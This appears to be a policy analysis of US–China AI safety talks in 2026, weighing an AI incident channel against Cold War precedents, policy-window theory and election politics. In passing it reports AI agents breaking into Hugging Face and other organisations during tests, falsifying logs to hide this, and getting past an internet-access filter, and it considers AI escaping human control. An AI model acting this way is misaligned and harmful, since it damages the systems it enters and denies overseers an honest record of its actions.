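The talks have already survived one serious dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Existing controls limited direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi still met Trump, and China's account of the meeting included a request for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

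The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Bessent's department was tightening controls on China's AI industry while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Beijing. The administration evidently considers the two policies compatible, and China is willing to talk on those terms for now. Chip controls did not prevent the 2024 Geneva meeting either.

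But both governments had strong reasons to avoid a rupture in November, and those reasons may weaken. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats intend to press for stricter chip controls after the new Congress meets in January (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). In early December, China denounced an American warning to companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). If the trade truce ends without a replacement, Bessent and He may have no regular meeting at which to discuss AI.

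The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls him Xi's "best option", since officials in Beijing attribute the latest controls to divisions within his administration. Courting Trump is a sensible way for China to limit the damage, but it does little to build support for the talks among others in Washington.

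Some experts see signs that the relationship is becoming less dependent on the two presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute. Very little of that capacity is visible yet on AI.

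A later president might keep the talks for the same reasons Trump revived them. Accident warnings take little effort and are useful to both countries whoever is in office, and the Democratic pressure that Yang describes concerns chip sales. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. If he is right, the channel will stay modest, and a new president will have less to object to.

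An American president's attitude could still change with the balance of power. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. A successor who believed China was about to overtake the United States might fear revealing anything, or might become more interested in shared limits. The record so far doesn't show which is more likely.

### The hotline that lasted and the military talks that didn't

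During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to translate, encode and deliver. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. The United States treated the memorandum as a binding executive agreement, and a technical annex set out the cable route, equipment and languages. The line opened that August and carried printed text, though it later became known as the red telephone. Operators sent test messages every hour.

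President Johnson used the hotline during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft were flying toward it. Johnson told the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would need to carry similar messages that explain alarming activity before the other government misreads it.

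Later governments replaced the cables with satellite links and modernised the equipment. The line outlasted Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Soviet Union. But leaders may not use a line even if it stays open. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, a Kremlin spokesman said that Russia's secure line to the American president existed but was not in use.

China has broken off security talks with the United States over political disputes. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders and meetings on defence policy and safety at sea, and suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi agreed at their Woodside summit to restore the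 military contacts, fifteen months after China had cancelled them. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

| | Washington–Moscow hotline | US–China military talks | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public terms | Memorandum with a technical annex | Agreements on meetings and conduct | A sentence in each government's announcement |
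| Staff | Operators on duty day and night | Officials and officers who met periodically | None announced |
| Routine use | Hourly tests | Scheduled meetings and calls | None known |
| Connection to other disputes | Largely separate | China cancelled them over Taiwan | Grew out of trade talks |

The hotline was hard to use as a bargaining tool. Cutting it would have endangered the government that cut it, and its operators kept working whether or not the leaders had anything to discuss. Military meetings are easier to cancel in protest, because canceling them is a public gesture that does little immediate harm. Some Chinese strategists have also worried that better crisis communication would let American forces operate near China's coast with less fear of an accident, so they saw the contacts as something the United States wanted and China could withhold.

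As with nuclear war, both countries would suffer from a misunderstanding over an AI incident, which gives both a reason to keep talking. But a common interest is not enough to protect a channel, since the 2022 suspension also stopped talks on climate change, another shared danger. The AI arrangement is currently more like the military talks than the hotline. Little of it is in writing, no part of it operates every day, and its main officials also handle trade disputes.

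Both governments have begun to discuss better military communication. According to CBS News, China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. If the AI channel joined that system, it could use trained staff and secure equipment, and it would depend less on the trade truce. But it could also disappear along with other military contacts in the next dispute over Taiwan. A small civilian office with its own written rules might be safer.

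A line as reliable as the hotline would not be enough for AI. In 1963 each government controlled its own missiles and knew when it had launched one, whereas in 2026 a private company may learn that an AI has escaped days before its government does. Unless domestic rules require companies to report escapes, Washington or Beijing could have a working line and not know there was anything to warn the other about.

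The channel's first severe test could come before the next American president takes office in January 2029, judging by the military talks between the two countries. China broke off those talks twice in two years, each time over Taiwan and while Biden and Xi were both in office.

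## When do chances for agreement open, and what should be ready for them?

Chances for agreement open when a shock or an election makes leaders willing to act on a problem and someone already has a workable proposal for it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after news of the ozone hole, but negotiators had been preparing both for years. In 2026, break-ins by AI agents pushed AI safety up the agenda within weeks. By early December, the break-ins had led to voluntary commitments and many bills in Washington, but no new federal law.

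### Why a shock is not enough

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three processes that run largely independently. In one, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should solve. In another, specialists develop proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. In the third, elections, lobbying and public mood change what politicians are willing to do. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that major change needs all three to come together during a window of opportunity, and that most windows close before anyone uses them.

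A proposal usually has to exist before a chance for agreement opens, because attention shifts to other issues faster than specialists can draft one. Specialists may spend years making an idea technically workable, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues, and then wait for a problem they can attach it to. Politicians may not give a problem sustained attention until they know a solution exists.

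*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how later researchers have qualified this account. Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a window depends on how much the public already cares, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Other scholars distinguish an *agenda window*, when politicians take a proposal seriously, from a *decision window*, when they adopt it and when vetoes and party numbers matter much more.

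Kingdon's theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards, since one can say that a window was open if a law passed and shut if it failed. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether the theory is more than a flexible metaphor. It is more useful if the dates show that a proposal existed before the shock and that leaders changed their minds after it. Kingdon also studied one government, while an international agreement needs willing politicians in at least two countries at once.

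### The test ban and the ozone hole

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat eight years before the crisis, in 1954, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon called for a halt to nuclear tests.

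In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain had already offered a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to settle for it. After the talks on inspections stalled, Khrushchev accepted a ban that didn't cover underground tests in July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

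Negotiators could finish the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly because they left out the hardest part, underground testing, which continued for decades. But the treaty is still in force, even though Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev out of power within fifteen months of the signing.

Scientists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

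The ozone hole's influence on the Montreal Protocol is uncertain. Scientists had not yet settled the hole's cause when governments signed the agreement, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down its role. Industry's position had also changed by then, as DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had backed international limits in 1986. The discovery probably added urgency to talks already scheduled under the Vienna Convention.

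Nuclear accident reporting is a closer parallel to an AI incident channel. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials told other countries nothing for two days. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that affect other countries. The drafters could build on guidelines for reporting such accidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

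All three cases are successes, so they show how windows work when governments use them but give little evidence of how often that happens. An agenda window can open without a decision window, as it did after a gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Four months later, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers had wide public support but failed to get the 60 votes it needed in the US Senate.

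### What the AI incidents of 2026 set in motion

The July attack on Hugging Face, which began during a safety exercise, involved nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models. The agents falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

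Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got past a filter on its internet access. The pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided their length. The pauses made the problem harder to dismiss, because both companies had strong commercial reasons to continue.

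Governments responded quickly, but several of their measures had started before the attack.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Connection to the summer's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act in the US House | 23 July | Direct |
| White House framework for model reviews | 3 August | Already due under the June order |
| FRONTIER Act in the US House | June draft, later a separate bill | Began earlier; the incidents probably influenced the revision |
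| Bipartisan talks in the Senate | September | Mostly a different trigger |
| US–China incident channel | 26 September | Probable, but the dialogue dates from May |
| White House accord | 29 September | Cannot be separated from other causes |
| British promise to consider rules on AI incidents | 12 October | Probable |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Direct |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest response to the attack. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

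Yet the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model, and the breach began during a test. Specialists would probably have caught this gap if they had had a year to criticise the proposal.

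By September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writes that sources told Semafor the main reason for the bill was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. On 15 September, two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus that day as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

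The Trump administration also created new bodies, including a "Super Intelligence Force" announced in October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A Justice Department task force followed on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, categories that don't cover a company that loses control of its own agents.

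The incident channel with China comes closest to Kingdon's pattern. Both governments could see the danger, they already had a dialogue for discussing it under the May agreement, and both leaders wanted a successful summit. They announced the channel about ten weeks after the attack became public, apparently before anyone had a finished proposal for how it would work.

### What the midterms changed

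The elections of 3 November made the politics more favourable to AI regulation, although AI was only one issue among many. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more voters named concerns such as corruption and the cost of living than named AI and data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI rarely decided votes but considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the result.

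Campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate claimed success. Public First, which supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the group's higher success rate is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

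There is still little opening for federal AI legislation. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override it. Democrats also disagree among themselves about what to pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists proposals ranging from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and reports that no consensus had emerged by 4 December.

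Voters' worries may also lead Congress toward other subjects. Signé describes a 2024 study of social media by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI influenced Congress when people discussed its economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. The first votes after the midterms fit that pattern, with the bills on dangerous models still waiting. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

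Events can also create opportunities for measures that make cooperation harder. In late October a suspected Chinese espionage case involving the chipmaker Nvidia became public, and Lau and colleagues describe how the scandal strengthened the push to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Supporters already had draft text and a bill to attach it to. The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* expresses hope that the new Congress will use its control of spending to push the White House into talks with China on AI safety, but also predicts that Congress will tighten the chip rules. Congress can fund talks and demand reports on them, but it can't negotiate in the president's place.

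### Why a hawk may find agreement easier to sell

Trump's hostility to regulation and his tough language on China might help him sell an agreement with Beijing. President Nixon's anti-communist record made it hard for critics to call his 1972 visit to China naive. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether voters give hawks, leaders who favour confrontation, more freedom to make peace than doves.

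Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment with 1,200 Americans in the spring of 2017. Participants read about a fictional president in 2027, during a tense period with China. The stories varied in whether he was a hawk or a dove and in which party he belonged to. In half of them he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and in the rest he changed nothing.

The peaceful gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for the dove but only 12 for the hawk. When participants then read that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove remained less popular than if he had done nothing. Voters trusted that a hawk who made peace had good reasons, and came to see him as more moderate.

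An AI incident channel requires less than pulling back troops, so agreeing to one would probably do a leader less political damage, and being a hawk would probably help less. Disapproval in a survey also doesn't necessarily mean losing an election. And being a hawk helps a leader win support for a deal at home, not get the other country to agree to it. Trump faced little resistance to meeting North Korea's leader in 2018, but their talks collapsed in Hanoi the next year.

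The other government's preferences matter too. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that doves are better placed than hawks to make peace in autocracies, because they want it more and do not need voters to trust them. Both cases in the paper pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove: Reagan with Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Xi does not face voters either, so on this theory his own interest in an AI agreement matters more than his reputation at home.

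Foreign governments may also be less receptive to hawks. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that this could cancel out hawks' advantage at home. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* finds that rivals concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because they want to keep that dove in office. Beijing may have a similar motive to make concessions to Trump, despite his reputation, if it expects his successors to be tougher.

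*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) predicted in April 2025 that Trump's taste for deals could create an opening with China on AI, even though his administration was then dismissing AI safety and fighting a trade war. Thirteen months later the two governments agreed to a dialogue, which partly bears out the prediction. So far the dialogue has produced talks and an outline of a warning line, but not the verified commitments that Brundage and Werner wanted.

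A deal that is easy for a hawk to sell may still be vulnerable to the next president. If politics is mainly about undoing what the other side did, as Mattes fears, a Democrat could drop Trump's arrangement with Xi because it was Trump's. Nixon's opening to China suggests otherwise, since Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, extended it in 1979 by establishing full diplomatic relations. A dove who succeeds a hawk inherits a policy close to what the dove wanted anyway. The greater risk is a hawk who inherits a dove's deal, wants to cancel it and has supporters who would approve, as Trump did with Obama's Iran deal. But the Carter precedent may be a weaker guide now, because American politics is more polarised than it was in 1979 and many Democrats want tougher chip controls on China.

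### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much it matters whether an agreement can survive unfavourable governments. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for clarity, not estimates. Suppose two governments each favour cooperation in half of all terms, independently of each other and of their own past. They make or keep a deal whenever both favour it, which happens in a quarter of terms. In any other term, an existing deal survives with probability *s*.

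In the long run, deals must start as often as they end. If *F* is the share of terms with a deal in force, then:

*(1 − F) × 0.25 = F × 0.75 × (1 − s)*

Solving for *F* gives:

*F = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75(1 − s))*

If one government always favours cooperation, both favour it in half of all terms, so 0.5 replaces both 0.25 and 0.75.

| Chance of surviving an unfavourable term | Both governments vary | One government always in favour |
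|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 91% |

A durable deal between two changeable governments is in force more often (77%) than a fragile deal with one steady partner (67%). Negotiators can influence *s*, for example by adding a notice period or training permanent staff, but they cannot choose who wins the next election.

The long wait for a possible deal is the more worrying result. When both governments vary, an average of three terms pass before the first term in which a deal is possible, or twelve years if terms last four years. If one government is steady, the average wait falls to one term, or four years.

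The model leaves out a great deal. Favourable terms overlap more often than it assumes. Leaders change policy within a term, as Trump did in 2026, and China has no fixed terms. Talks can fail even when both sides want a deal. A demanding agreement, such as a limit on training, would probably have a lower *s* than an exchange of incident reports. The model's least realistic assumption, given how fast AI changes, is that a deal in 2040 is worth as much as one in 2028.

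### Four-year terms and four-month doublings

METR, an American research nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system succeeds at half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates, including Anthropic's, put the recent doubling time at about four months.

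If the length doubled every four months, it would grow almost fivefold in the nine months between the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, and 128-fold in the 28 months between the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. Over a four-year presidential term it would grow about 4,000-fold, or about 116-fold if it doubled only every seven months.

These figures are not forecasts, because progress could slow and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure systems beyond about 16 hours. A system that handles tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, a proposal written around the abilities of today's models will be out of date by the next presidential election. Proposals held until a chance for agreement opens therefore need regular revision and should not depend on one measure of capability.

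### What to prepare in unfavourable years

Rules for warning other governments are the obvious place to start, because the US–China channel already exists but lacks them. Officials or outside experts could draft them now, without a summit, and test them with invented incidents. The new AI safety caucus in the US House plans something similar on a small scale. According to Lau and colleagues, it will respond rapidly to AI incidents, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find the cause and advise Congress.

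**Methods for checking compliance** take longer to develop, so work on them needs to start earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that capped the size of underground nuclear tests, but doubts about verification delayed its entry into force until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Brundage and Werner suggest that experiment as a model for AI, where governments would probably track the use of computing power. Engineers could test such methods in one friendly country's data centres before any rival agrees to them.

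Drafters should also prepare weaker and stronger versions of the same agreement. The partial test ban was available in 1963 because American and British officials had written it alongside a complete ban. For AI, a weaker version might require governments to exchange incident reports, and a stronger one might add joint investigation. Leaders may always take the weaker version and consider the problem solved. A scheduled review, like the one that let members tighten the Montreal Protocol, makes this less likely.

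Some work can go ahead under governments with no interest in AI safety. Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce AI risks and also serve one of those governments' real aims. Her examples include using AI to speed up vaccine development, which would help against engineered diseases, and planning for cyberattacks on essential services. She warns against disguising safety policy as something else.

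Signé describes tactics that help contested proposals pass, such as keeping opponents out of the process or moving in steps too small to reveal the full plan. These tactics may get an agreement adopted during a short window, but opponents who later discover what they agreed to have a good reason to cancel it. The arms treaties that survived several presidents had open support from both parties.

### What if the first disaster is too late?

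Critics can object that this approach depends on something going wrong. A theory based on policy areas where governments get another chance may fail for a technology that could cause irreversible harm. People could still repair the ozone layer after seeing the hole, but if an AI system escaped all human control, there might be no government left able to use the opportunity for agreement.

A disaster could also make rivals less willing to cooperate. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but a government hit by foreign AI agents might not know whether it faced an accident or an attack. If it blamed its rival, the people who wanted to end talks would gain influence.

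Some campaigners therefore want to stop first and negotiate afterwards. Irreplaceable, a new group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, calls for a halt to all development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. A halt would solve the timing problem, but Congress would have to pass it and then either get Trump's signature or override his veto. A halt therefore also needs a decision window, and it is harder to adopt than incident reporting.

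Chances for agreement can also open without a catastrophe. The July break-in was far from catastrophic, but it prompted a bill within days and probably helped produce the channel with China. Governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, banning military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, without a disaster there. Elections and summits also create opportunities on known dates. The new US Congress meets in January 2027, and Burnham wants the G20 to sign his compact that November. Drafters could aim for those dates instead of waiting for the next accident, although one may come before either date.
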